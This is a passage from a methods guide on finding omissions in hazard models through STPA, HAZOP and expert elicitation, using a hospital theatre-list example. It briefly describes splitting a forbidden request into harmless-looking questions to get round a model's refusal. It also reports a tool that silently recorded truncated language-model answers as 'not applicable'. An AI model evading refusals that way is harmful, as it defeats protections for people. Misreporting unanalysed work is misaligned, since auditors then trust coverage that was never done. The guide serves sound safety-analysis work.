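### From an unsafe action to its causes

In the last step, the analysts write loss scenarios, short accounts of how an unsafe action could occur or a safe one could fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake here is to list single factors such as "sensor failure" or "delay". Such a list doesn't show how the factors combine.

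In one scenario for the list that nobody reopens, a nurse records on Wednesday morning that the patient is worse. The system reads the entry that evening but sends no alert about lists already approved. Having heard nothing, the coordinator believes Monday's order is still right. In a second scenario, the system does send an alert, but it arrives among forty others on a night when one coordinator is covering two jobs. This brings in workload, which the developer had dismissed as the hospital's business. In a third, the coordinator reopens the list, but theatre staff are working from a copy they printed on Tuesday. The hazard remains even though the coordinator did everything right, so the auditor also has to ask how a changed list reaches the people who use it.

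Google had an outage in 2021 that closely resembles the first of these scenarios. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a program that reduced the computing quota of internal services that consistently used less than their share. The program received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could stop a mistaken cut, but nobody received notice of this one. The system stayed in a hazardous state for weeks until the cut took effect and caused a significant outage. The delay could have protected the service only if someone had known to use it, and the same is true of the three days between Monday's approval and Thursday's operation.

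Some causes lie in the controller's own logic. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein describes a planned system for showing road closures on Google Maps. The design compared each new file of closures with the previous file and added whatever had changed. If the system failed to add a closure for a parade, the next file would still contain that closure, so the comparison would show no change and the closure would never appear on the map. The designers had assumed that the previous file matched the map. Leveson and Thomas list this as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes that its earlier command succeeded. Klein and the developers found this flaw and about two other gaps in an hour and a half, before anyone had built the system.

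### What is complete and what is not

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete". A controller either acts or does not, and if it acts, the action may be wrong for the situation, or right but badly timed or of the wrong length. A table for n control actions therefore has 4n cells. A reviewer can quickly see whether any are blank, which makes unfinished work easier to spot than in most other ways of searching for hazards.

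But a filled cell may still be incomplete, because one cell can hold several unsafe actions. Leveson and Thomas give three for a single braking command. In the hospital, the "given wrongly" cell should probably also cover approving the list of the wrong theatre. If nobody had thought of that action, a full table would not reveal the omission.

The bigger uncertainty is over n. If the theatre developer lists only "approve the list" and "change a place", the table has 8 cells. Adding "reopen the list" brings it to 12, and adding the managers' decision about staffing brings it to 16. The 8-cell table looks as complete as the 16-cell one because a missing action or controller has no row, so it leaves no blank cells.

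Losses and boundaries have the same weakness. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars halted a ferry service in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and every car had to be towed ashore. An analyst who drew the boundary around the car and its driver could have filled in every cell for the device without thinking of a ferry.

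STPA corrects some of its own gaps. If an unsafe action matches none of the listed hazards, a hazard may be missing, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to go back and revise the list. They also say that mistaking a command for feedback rarely matters much, because a later step examines the feedback as well. These corrections work only on things that somebody has already put in the diagram.

Different analysts include different things in a control structure. Carlucci and colleagues expected this of their own model of a frontier AI company, and a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University gives some idea of the effect. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes how two teams studied a swarm of AI-controlled drones guarding a base. The defenders used a version of STPA adapted for security. The attackers used a modified form of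 it and knew less about the system, so they based their own conceptual structure on the tasks that such a swarm must perform. Every responsibility in the attackers' structure turned out to exist in the defenders' system.

Both teams named the same four losses and most of the same hazards, but only the attackers listed a drone becoming uncontrollable. They then devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant and 10 at least partly successful. The defenders had followed a systematic method but failed to anticipate 11 of the 21. The teams had different jobs and different information, so this is not a clean measure of how much analysts vary. It is still a good reason to have two people draw the control structure separately, as with STECA, and to keep both drawings.

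The developer's own structure may also change while analysts are working on it. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019), a study of vehicles that coordinate with one another, reports that the preliminary architecture changed several times as the team drew the diagram. These changes were good for the design, but they mean that each drawing needs a date if it is to be used in an audit.

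### Evidence from use at Google

Google has published more about its experience with STPA than most software companies have. In its pilot study, which Mylius summarises from a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding these at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The result is encouraging for such a small team, but it is a judgment about what would have happened, and important defects are easier to recognise when you know which incidents followed.

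The later evidence is partly free of this problem, because Google's engineers found the causes before any outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses of some of the company's most complex systems, each taking a few engineer-weeks, found hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of impacts. They do not say how many scenarios the engineers missed, which an auditor would need to know to judge completeness.

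*STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a smaller analysis, of a programme that selects training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months. The work took about 50 hours in total. The presenters considered the result accurate but "not exhaustive". An auditor with limited time could start with the worst loss, as long as they report which losses they left out.

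Google has also changed the method. Jeffrey Snover, another Google engineer, says in the podcast that designers using the MIT approach are expected to deal with every scenario, as they would for a nuclear plant, and that this does not suit commercial software. Klein's team ranks scenarios by how many ways each can occur and, above all, by how much it would cost to prevent. That ranking is reasonable for deciding what to repair first, but a reference list should include causes however expensive they are to fix. If a developer gives an auditor a ranked list, the auditor should ask for the list as it stood before the ranking.

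Getting people to use STPA has been harder than getting them interested in it. When Google first offered a three-day workshop, registration filled within days, but only about half of those registered came. Holthaus reports that most attendees enjoyed it but never tried the method on their own systems. A developer's claim to have trained its staff in STPA is therefore weak evidence that anyone has carried out an analysis.

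The strongest claims for STPA come from its creators, Leveson and Thomas, who write that in every comparison, STPA analysts found all the causes that older methods had found and many more, at lower cost. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only those using STPA found its cause. This is a good design because it removes the advantage of hindsight. Independent tests matter more here than further endorsements, and *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports one attempt.

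### Extending the analysis to machine learning

Several researchers have applied STPA to machine learning. Mylius cites case studies in which Rismani and colleagues (2024) traced unsafe control actions to loss scenarios in narrow AI systems, which are built for a limited task.

However, STPA as usually practised has a large gap, because it leaves out how the system was developed. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that used STPA on systems with machine-learning components, most often self-driving vehicles. Nearly all of the papers modelled the system only in operation, and according to the survey's table, just two also modelled the development process. This omission may do little harm with ordinary software, but with machine learning, the cause of a bad output may be how somebody collected the data or trained the model, which watching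 the finished system may not reveal.

Qi and colleagues propose an extension called DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for each stage of a model's life, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment, with the developers themselves as controllers. Adding records to a training set is a control action, so it gets four cells like any other. Suppose the theatre developer's engineer adds several years of records from a department that grades urgency on a milder scale than the others. The system learns the milder grades and ranks that department's patients too low. The surgeon raised this point in March, but the April draft left it out. An analysis that began at deployment would probably have missed it, because the coordinator sees only a plausible list.

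DeepSTPA also treats the model's individual layers as components, because Qi and colleagues found that no surveyed paper analysed anything smaller than a whole component. They demonstrated the approach on an automatic braking system whose network has layers with fairly clear functions, such as picking out features of an image. It may not help much with a large language model, where researchers often cannot say what a given layer does. Mylius leaves the inside of the model to interpretability research and applies STPA to the system around it. This is more practical for most audits of omissions, but the auditor should still include the people and decisions that produced the training data.

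### Language models as analysts

Filling in hundreds of cells is tedious, so several research groups have used language models to speed up parts of an STPA by drafting them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) reports one of the more thorough tests. In its tool, a language model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure from a description of the system. Ordinary code then creates one cell for each combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill every cell with either an unsafe action or a reason why that type does not apply, so it cannot skip one unnoticed.

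The code creates all 4n cells, so none are missing, but this was already the safest part of STPA. The n control actions still come from the model's free text. If that text omits hospital managers setting staffing levels, the code will create no cells for that action.

Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with five models from different companies on three systems: automatic emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. All five models completed every analysis, but the average number of unsafe actions they listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Repeat runs of four of the models with different random seeds mostly gave similar counts, so an auditor who ran one model three times might mistake consistency for completeness. A larger count is not necessarily better, since it can include trivial or mistaken entries. All five models date from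 2024 or 2025 and are well behind today's best, so the counts are weak evidence of what a current model would find.

With one model, the answers for eight slots were truncated. The tool recorded those slots as "not applicable" and noted that this was a fallback, but a reader who saw only the finished table would think that an analyst had considered those cells and ruled them out.

Comparing two analyses was also difficult. The tool originally matched items by identifier, so it reported total disagreement when two models had only given the same controller different names. A replacement that compared words still missed many paraphrases, and a check based on meaning raised the match rates by 43 to 61 percentage points. Auditors will have the same difficulty comparing a reference list with a developer's register, because "stale approval" and "patient deteriorates after ranking" may describe the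 same variable or two different ones.

Tetteh and colleagues also tested written instructions for the model. They sent it 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice, such as inventing a safety standard or skipping a type of unsafe action. With 21 instructions specific to hazard analysis, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. In an earlier exploratory run, stronger instructions also seemed to make the model cover more of the hazards peculiar to AI tools, but the researchers reported that this result disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings.

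The most important gap is that no practising safety engineers scored the analyses, so this work doesn't show how many of the 183 unsafe actions experts would accept, or how many important ones they would add. An automated judge agreed only moderately with the researchers' keyword scanner (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The experiments cost tens of dollars in total, so an auditor can afford to run several models and pool their suggestions. The system description the auditor gives the models matters at least as much as using several of them. When Tetteh and colleagues shortened the description of one system and left out a component, the tool's output included nothing about that component. If auditors give a model the developer's own account of the theatre system, which omits what happens between Monday and Thursday, the model may well reproduce that omission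 in a fully completed table. Auditors should write the description themselves, after talking to a nurse and a coordinator.

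## Searching for missing causes with guide words (HAZOP)

STPA starts from who controls what, so it can miss a cause if the analysts left the relevant controller out of their diagram. An auditor can build a second reference list by going through the design one part at a time, using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team writes down what each part should do, then uses a fixed set of short prompts, called guide words, to think of ways the part could behave differently.

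### How a session runs

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, devised HAZOP in the 1970s. According to *Applying a semi-quantitative risk assessment on petroleum production unit*, it became standard only after an explosion killed 28 people at a British chemical plant. Railways, food companies and nuclear plants later adopted it. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, publishes the current international guide, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

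In the classic version, people from several disciplines sit round a diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. They divide it into nodes, such as a tank or a length of pipe, and state the design intent of each, for example "carry 200 litres of coolant a minute to the reactor". Then they pick a parameter, such as flow or temperature, and combine it with a guide word to describe a deviation from that intent. *Dynamic risk assessment of hospital oxygen supply system* writes this as guide word + parameter = deviation. For example, "no" plus "flow" gives "no coolant reaches the reactor".

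"No" means that the intended thing does not happen at all. "More" and "less" refer to changes in its quantity, and "early" and "late" to changes in its timing. "As well as" means that something extra happens alongside it, and "part of" means that only some of it happens. "Reverse" means that the opposite happens, and "other than" means that something completely different happens instead.

For each deviation, the team records possible causes, the consequences and any existing safeguards, in that order. As in STPA, the team should not drop an entry just because a safeguard exists. *HAZOP failure* (Feltoe, 2013) advises design engineers to assume that the safeguards have failed, and to assess them only after the team has identified the hazards.

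### Laboratory results in the hospital example

One node of the theatre-list system is the flow of laboratory results into the urgency score. The auditor might state its intent as "each evening, the score uses every result from the patient's latest blood sample, with the right value and for the right patient". The parameters are the results that arrive, their values, their timing and the patient they belong to. Nine guide words and four parameters make 36 combinations. Some, such as "reverse patient", are meaningless. The table shows the more useful ones.

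| Guide word and parameter | Deviation | Possible cause | In the developer's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No results | Nothing arrives from the laboratory | The network link is down | Yes, as a missing record (M) |
| More or less, value | A value is far too high or too low | The laboratory has changed its units | No |
| As well as, results | Last month's results arrive with the new ones | The laboratory resends an old batch | No |
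| Part of the results | Some tests arrive, and the system treats them as the full set | The laboratory releases results in stages | Only on paper |
| Reverse, results | The score influences the results | The laboratory tests samples from high-ranked patients first | No |
| Other than, patient | The results belong to somebody else | A nurse swaps two labels | No |
| Early, timing | A provisional value arrives before anyone has checked it | The laboratory is short of staff | No |
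| Late, timing | Results arrive after the evening's calculation | The courier misses a collection | Partly, because M ignores arrival times |

The "reverse" row is plausible because a patient whom the system ranks too low on Monday would wait longer for the results that could correct the ranking on Tuesday.

The "part of" row takes more work. Suppose a surgeon orders six tests on one sample, and five results arrive by the afternoon. The sixth is late because its reading was abnormal and a technician is running the test again. The hospital's record system marks the whole sample as "reported" when the first result comes in, and the ranking software fills in a normal value for the missing result. The patient therefore looks stable that evening, despite needing an operation the next day.

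The developer may answer that M already covers this, since part of the record is missing. By M's definition that is true. But the developer counts M from records that its software flags as incomplete, and this record has no flag. The omitted variable is whether the system takes a partial result for a complete one. Let C be 1 if it does so and the outstanding test would have moved the patient up the list, and 0 otherwise. The equation for a bad proposal becomes

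P = max(R, M, C).

In this case the developer would record R, M and O as 0, so its version of H = |P − O| gives no hazard, while the corrected version gives H = 1.

The reason for the delay also affects how often C is 1. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one of the six results is still missing for 5% of urgent patients when the system calculates the score. The laboratory repeats tests because their readings are abnormal, so the late test might be the decisive one 60% of the time, which would make C 1 for 3% of urgent patients (0.05 × 0.6). If the late test were no more likely to be decisive than the other five, the figure would be about 0.8% (0.05 ÷ 6). A script that deletes pages from records at random would not reveal the variable or the tendency for the late test to be the decisive one.

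### Nodes in software and machine learning

HAZOP's original vocabulary suits fluids in pipes. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that the standard has no guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. Software engineers can keep most of the old words by treating data as what flows. A HAZOP study of a machine learning system also needs nodes for the work people do before anyone uses the system.

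*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP for an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. The analysis covers three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the machine-learning model, and the model's internal layers. Data collection and labelling are nodes on the life-cycle level, where the guide word "less" means a smaller amount of data and "part of" can mean an incomplete definition or setting. The paper also adds five guide words: wrong, invalid, incomplete, perturbed (an attacker has altered the data) and incapable (nobody can label some of the data). The system-level analysis showed that the vehicle might misclassify an obstacle, but the analysts had to examine the labelling node to trace poor accuracy to people's labelling mistakes.

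In the theatre system, the labels are past patients' urgency grades. Applying the guide word "other than" to them raises the surgeon's point again, that departments grade urgency differently.

The training objective should also be a node. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows what a HAZOP might find there, although the study did not use one. It examined the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for severe infections. The system's developers had trained it on a reward that depended only on whether patients were alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. Festor and colleagues defined four dangerous situations in which a patient gets too much or too little of a treatment, much as a HAZOP team would with "more" and "less". They then added a penalty for each and retrained the system.

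Across 984,269 recorded decision points, human clinicians made one of these unsafe choices 21,489 times. The original system would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929. The improvement was modest, and the count covers only the four dangers experts thought of. Still, a developer who tested only the system's outputs might never have asked what its objective left out.

How users respond is harder to fit into a worksheet. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, write that HAZOP and its software variant SHARD do not explicitly model feedback loops, clinicians' trust, or how clinicians interpret explanations. An auditor can partly make up for this by adding a node for the coordinator's review, with the intent "check each urgent patient's place against the record". The guide word "less" then gives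 the case where the coordinator checks fewer places because the list is usually right. The worksheet can record this, but STPA is better for tracing its effects through the feedback loop.

Some analysts prefer guide words made for AI. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, proposes misinterpretation, bias amplification, overconfidence, drift and generalisation failure for a self-driving factory vehicle. Under "misinterpretation", the worksheet lists a vehicle mistaking a reflective floor for open space. These words are easy to use, but each names a fault that AI specialists already know about. A general guide word such as "other than" is vaguer and more tiring to use, but it can help a team find a fault that has no name yet. An auditor would benefit from using both kinds.

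Chambers also warns that a fault detector listed in the safeguards column should not count as independent protection if the developer trained it on data similar to the main system's, because both may fail on the same unusual input. The worksheet is conceptual and leaves out hardware faults, so it illustrates the method but does not measure how well the method works.

### What published applications found

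The largest application of HAZOP to AI is a checklist of hazards for computer vision. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked on it for a year and produced over 900 entries. They based it on a generic model of a vision system so that it would apply to many products. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel et al., 2015) then compared the list with popular test datasets for stereo vision, in which software judges depth from two cameras. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports that existing datasets mostly show standard situations and contain few of the listed hazards.

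This is close to an audit of omissions, with the checklist as the reference list and the test data as the developer's hazard model. The researchers also checked whether their entries mattered, and found that six stereo algorithms did worse on the listed hazards than on average. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017), a later study of five datasets, found the same kind of link with nine algorithms and listed test cases that none of the datasets covered. The results are good evidence that the entries describe real difficulties, but they can't show how many difficulties the nine experts missed.

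Health applications of HAZOP are smaller. In *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, Aftab (2025) applied a HAZOP variant to a chatbot that calculates insulin doses for diabetes in pregnancy. The two hazards were a wrong dose and no dose. Aftab then used SHARD on a conversational agent in NHS hospitals, with nodes from the patient's call to the supervisor's input. Aftab concluded that the approach helps identify context-dependent failures.

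In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Menon and Rainer (2025) tried using guide words to identify ethical harms from an assistive robot. The five participants ran out of time before covering every combination, but still found hazards missing from the usual lists, such as the erosion of a user's confidence. They thought the discussion after the guide words was the most useful part. With so few people and no comparison group, it is hard to tell how many of these hazards they would have found without the guide words.

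### Complete for the chosen nodes

In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten oil and gas operators from the early 1990s, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues list nearly complete coverage of deviations as one of HAZOP's attractions. But a HAZOP covers only the deviations of the nodes and parameters somebody chose to list, and an STPA table has the same kind of limit. If the auditor had left "patient" out of the parameters for laboratory results, nobody would have combined it with "other than", and the table would not include the swapped labels.

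A deeper limit is that HAZOP assumes problems arise only from deviations, as Qi and colleagues note. When the patient gets worse on Wednesday, nothing has deviated from the intent of the laboratory node, because all the results arrived on time on Monday evening and the score used them correctly. The auditor therefore cannot find the problem by applying guide words to that node. To find it, the auditor needs another node, the approved list between Monday and Thursday, with the intent that its order stays right until the operations take place. Applying "part of" to that intent gives the deviation that the order stays right for only some of that time.

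Rushton and colleagues warn that a team can also raise the right deviation but miss its cause. The theatre developer's engineers might well combine "part of" with "results", agree that the laboratory sends each set in a single message, and write "no credible cause", when a technician could have told them about repeated tests. The same cause can come up again under "late", which gives them another chance to find it. Rushton and colleagues see this repetition as a strength, but add that it makes meetings tedious and people may stop offering ideas.

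Working node by node has another drawback. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, a study of a self-driving bus, argues that ordinary HAZOP leaves unclear how a risk in one module affects later modules, or whether they can correct it. In the hospital, the team examining the laboratory node might list the coordinator as a safeguard, while the team examining the coordinator's node might assume that the results are complete. Each entry is sensible by itself, but together they leave the patient unprotected when the results are incomplete.

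Developers sometimes argue that a hazard analysis is complete because of who did it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a template that treats the analysis as complete and valid if suitably qualified people follow appropriate methods. That is a reasonable minimum, but Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, point out that expert judgment gives no systematic basis for completeness and that hazards nobody has encountered before may be hard to identify. An auditor who accepts the team's qualifications can still want separate evidence of how much such teams miss.

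### When the design intent is unclear

Guide words describe deviations from an intended function, so the analyst must first define that function. A coolant pipe has a single function, but people may use a general-purpose model to draft contracts, write software and ask about medical symptoms. *ARGOS* (2026) makes this objection about robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It argues that existing hazard analyses, which start from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift", fail when each new instruction can create behaviour that is not on the list. The objection applies at least as strongly to a general-purpose language model.

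The best reply is to state the intent for each deployment. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to rank patients can write the same sentence about laboratory results as a hospital with purpose-built software. The intent also doesn't have to come from an engineering specification. Menon and Rainer measured deviations from what the robot's users expect, and users have expectations of a product even if its designers never wrote any down. The difficulty is also older than AI. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* observes that strict deviation analysis usually needs a well-defined model of the system, which the records of clinical services don't always provide, so it treated guide words more loosely, as prompts.

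This reply works well for a hospital or a company that builds on somebody else's model, but less well for the model's developer, which can't foresee every deployment. The developer can at least analyse its largest known uses and any behaviour it has promised to prevent. If it has promised that the model will "refuse to help with break-ins", an analyst applying the guide word "part of" might consider a user who splits the request into five harmless-looking questions. The analysis will still miss uses that nobody has described, and the auditor should say so in the scope.

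### Reviewing a developer's HAZOP record

If the developer has already done a HAZOP, an auditor can learn a good deal from the record before repeating any of the work, but should first find out what the team chose to write down. Rushton and colleagues found that some operators recorded only the deviations that led to action, some also recorded hazards that the design already dealt with, and others made an entry for every guide word. If the team made an entry for every guide word, a blank means that somebody skipped a step, but if it recorded only actions, a blank may mean that the team discussed the deviation and was satisfied, so the auditor should mark it "unknown" and ask.

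Laying the record out as a grid, with nodes down the side and guide words across the top, helps the auditor spot nodes the team did not examine, which appear as empty rows. These are often unusual conditions. Rushton and colleagues considered some companies' procedures deficient on start-up, shutdown and maintenance. For the hospital, such conditions would include the week after a software update and a night when the system is down and staff use a paper list. The auditor should also compare the rows with an independent description of the system to find any nodes the team never defined.

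An empty column means the team skipped that guide word. "Reverse" and "as well as" are likely omissions because they take more imagination than "no". Entries that get shorter towards the end of each day suggest that the team was tired or short of time. Feltoe says the two most common problems are too little time and a design that nobody had properly reviewed beforehand. A rough calculation can show whether the team had too little time. Ten nodes with 36 combinations each, at five minutes per combination, would take 30 hours, so a team that reports finishing in an afternoon must have left out most of the combinations or barely discussed them.

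Repeated entries of "no credible cause" need more care, because many will be correct. Feltoe accepts that a team may agree at the outset to treat some very unlikely failures as not credible, but he worries more about the engineer who answers every deviation with "that can't happen". The auditor can sample these entries, ask for the reason behind each, and show them to somebody who does the work. If a laboratory technician can name a cause for three out of twenty in a few minutes, the other entries should be rechecked too.

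The attendance list may explain the gaps. Suppose the theatre developer's team consisted of four software engineers and a product manager, with a surgeon available by telephone and nobody from the laboratory or the wards. Feltoe warns that a specialist on call answers only the questions other people think to ask. The auditor should also check who led the meetings, because a leader who designed the system may defend it, and a project manager may defend the budget.

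Finally, the auditor checks whether the developer changed the system between the date of the HAZOP record and the release. A HAZOP provides little information about parts that changed afterwards, and Rushton and colleagues saw little evidence that small modifications bring only small dangers. The auditor also checks whether the developer completed the recorded actions before release. UK Ministry of Defence guidance lists following actions through as one of the aims of any HAZOP. If an entry from April reads "ask the laboratory whether it releases results in stages" and nobody had asked by the launch on 1 June, the developer can hardly argue that it never thought of the question.

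## Asking experts what the model leaves out

A laboratory technician may immediately know why test results arrive in stages, when four software engineers would never have thought of the reason. So an auditor can learn a lot by asking people who know the setting what could go wrong. Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking them that limits how much they influence one another. It gives the auditor a third source for the reference list, after STPA and HAZOP, and doesn't need a diagram of the system.

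### Asking for numbers and asking for causes

An auditor who asks a theatre coordinator how often patients' records are incomplete will get a number that may be too high or too low. If the auditor instead asks what else could put an urgent patient too low on the list, the coordinator will name some causes, and the likely error is leaving others out.

Researchers designed most elicitation methods to get numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, defines elicitation as a way to produce probability estimates and quantify uncertainty. In fields such as nuclear power, engineers often had a diagram of how an accident could unfold but too little data on how often each step happens. Numbers are also easier to work with. An analyst can average five experts' probabilities and later compare the result with events. There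 is no obvious way to average five lists of missing variables, and no complete list to check them against.

The best-known fault in experts' estimates is overconfidence. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people gave ranges they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value. The true value fell outside those ranges 20% to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

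### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the Delphi method dates from the mid-twentieth century and relies on repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. A facilitator sends each expert the same questions, and the experts answer separately. The facilitator then sends back a summary of the answers and reasons, without names. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

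The IDEA protocol is a shorter version that adds a discussion between the experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps. The experts investigate the question and estimate alone, discuss their first estimates together, and estimate again, and then the facilitator aggregates the second estimates. To reduce overconfidence, each expert gives four figures: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest.

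The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The facilitator knows the answers to these questions and the experts don't. For a hospital panel, one might be "How many operations did this hospital postpone last March?" For each question an expert states three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i, pᵢ the share that should have, and N the number of questions, the calibration score is

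C = Pr(χ²₃ > 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Roughly, C is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

With 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets a calibration score, C, of about 0.62. An expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges missed half the true answers, gets about 0.0001. The facilitator weights each expert by C times an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose C is below a cut-off.

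Several parts of these protocols are useful for listing variables: answering alone first, hiding names, and holding a second round after everyone has seen the others' reasons. Averaging is not useful here, because a cause that only one nurse names may be the most valuable entry on the list, and a procedure that pushes the panel towards agreement would remove it.

Cooke's test questions can be only loosely adapted to this task. An auditor could describe to the experts a system that later had a well-investigated accident, then count how many of the known causes each expert lists. But this favours people who have read the investigation, and a low scorer may still know something about the ward that nobody else does. The scores are therefore better for deciding whether the panel needs more people than for discarding anyone's entries.

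### How much people leave out

*Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) summarises three years of experiments for the US Navy on how well people list possible explanations. In one experiment, professional car mechanics and students who knew something about cars read descriptions of faulty cars and thought aloud about the causes. The mechanics listed an average of 3.36 causes per problem and the students 3.43. When the researchers pooled everyone's lists and removed illogical entries, they had 17.8 causes per problem, so a typical participant had found about 19% of the pool. The experiment could not separate plausible causes from implausible ones, so some of the causes a participant missed may have been far-fetched.

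The participants also greatly overestimated how complete their lists were. Each had estimated the probability that their own list contained the real cause. The researchers assigned those probabilities to the causes in the pool, and the total was 5.04, though it should not exceed 1.

The better-known 1978 fault-tree study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice that causes are missing from someone else's list, which is closer to an auditor's problem than listing causes themselves. People sometimes cite it for how few causes people can list, but in Slovic and colleagues' retelling, the participants didn't list any. Students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with six main branches and one for "all other problems", and divided 100 failures among them. Other students saw the diagram with three branches removed. They should have moved the missing branches'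 share to "other", but moved only a small part of it. Mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience did little better.

| Who saw the diagram | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 7.8% | n/a |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

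*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three proposed explanations for the effect: the missing causes do not come to mind (availability), the branches are ambiguous, and people find the diagram credible. Whichever explanation is right, a developer that shows its hazard model to specialists and hears no objection has learned very little about whether the model is complete.

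### Working alone, then pooling

Gettys and colleagues also measured how much groups add. Their participants saw some of the courses a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. The researchers used university records to calculate the probability that each list contained the right major. It averaged 0.335 for people working alone, 0.427 for groups of four who talked, and 0.540 for the merged lists of four people who had never met. Talking therefore produced less than half the improvement that merging did, and a talking group of four did only as well as 1.8 people working separately.

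The merged lists usually stopped improving at 15 to 20 people. That figure comes from an easy task done by students at one university, so it is a poor guide to the size of an expert panel, but it suggests a fifth or sixth person is still worth asking.

Seeing an existing answer also narrows what people think of. In another experiment, participants had to guess what an unknown place might be, given that people spent little time there, it had unusual smells, and it opened only in business hours. Participants who first saw the suggestion "bakery" tended to add restaurants and flower shops, while those who saw "dump" tended to add chemical plants and public toilets. When the researchers asked for a place that fitted the facts "for another reason", the bias almost disappeared among those who could think of one. An auditor therefore has good reason to withhold the developer's model from the panel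 until its members have written their own lists.

Showing people a pooled list after they have given their own answers is useful, because they can recognise a cause they failed to recall. After participants finished the course task, Gettys and colleagues offered them suggestions drawn from other people's answers. The probability that a list contained the right subject rose from 0.477 to 0.570 for students and from 0.506 to 0.603 for professional course advisers, where the best possible score was 0.889.

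### Imagining that the deployment has failed

Another way to get longer lists is to change the question. In a premortem, the team assumes that the project has already failed and asks what went wrong. Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts this with an ordinary critique, in which people ask what might go wrong.

*The premortem*, a review of the research, calls the academic literature on premortems thin. It traces the usual claim to a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. Klein cites this result as a 30% improvement in identifying reasons correctly, but the experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were good. In a 2010 experiment with 178 students, a premortem lowered confidence in a plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. That is useful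 against overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the students found more causes.

The most relevant test is by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), also described in the review. Teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used premortems and others brainstormed, and a panel scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at identifying severe problems that had surprised the people on the real project.

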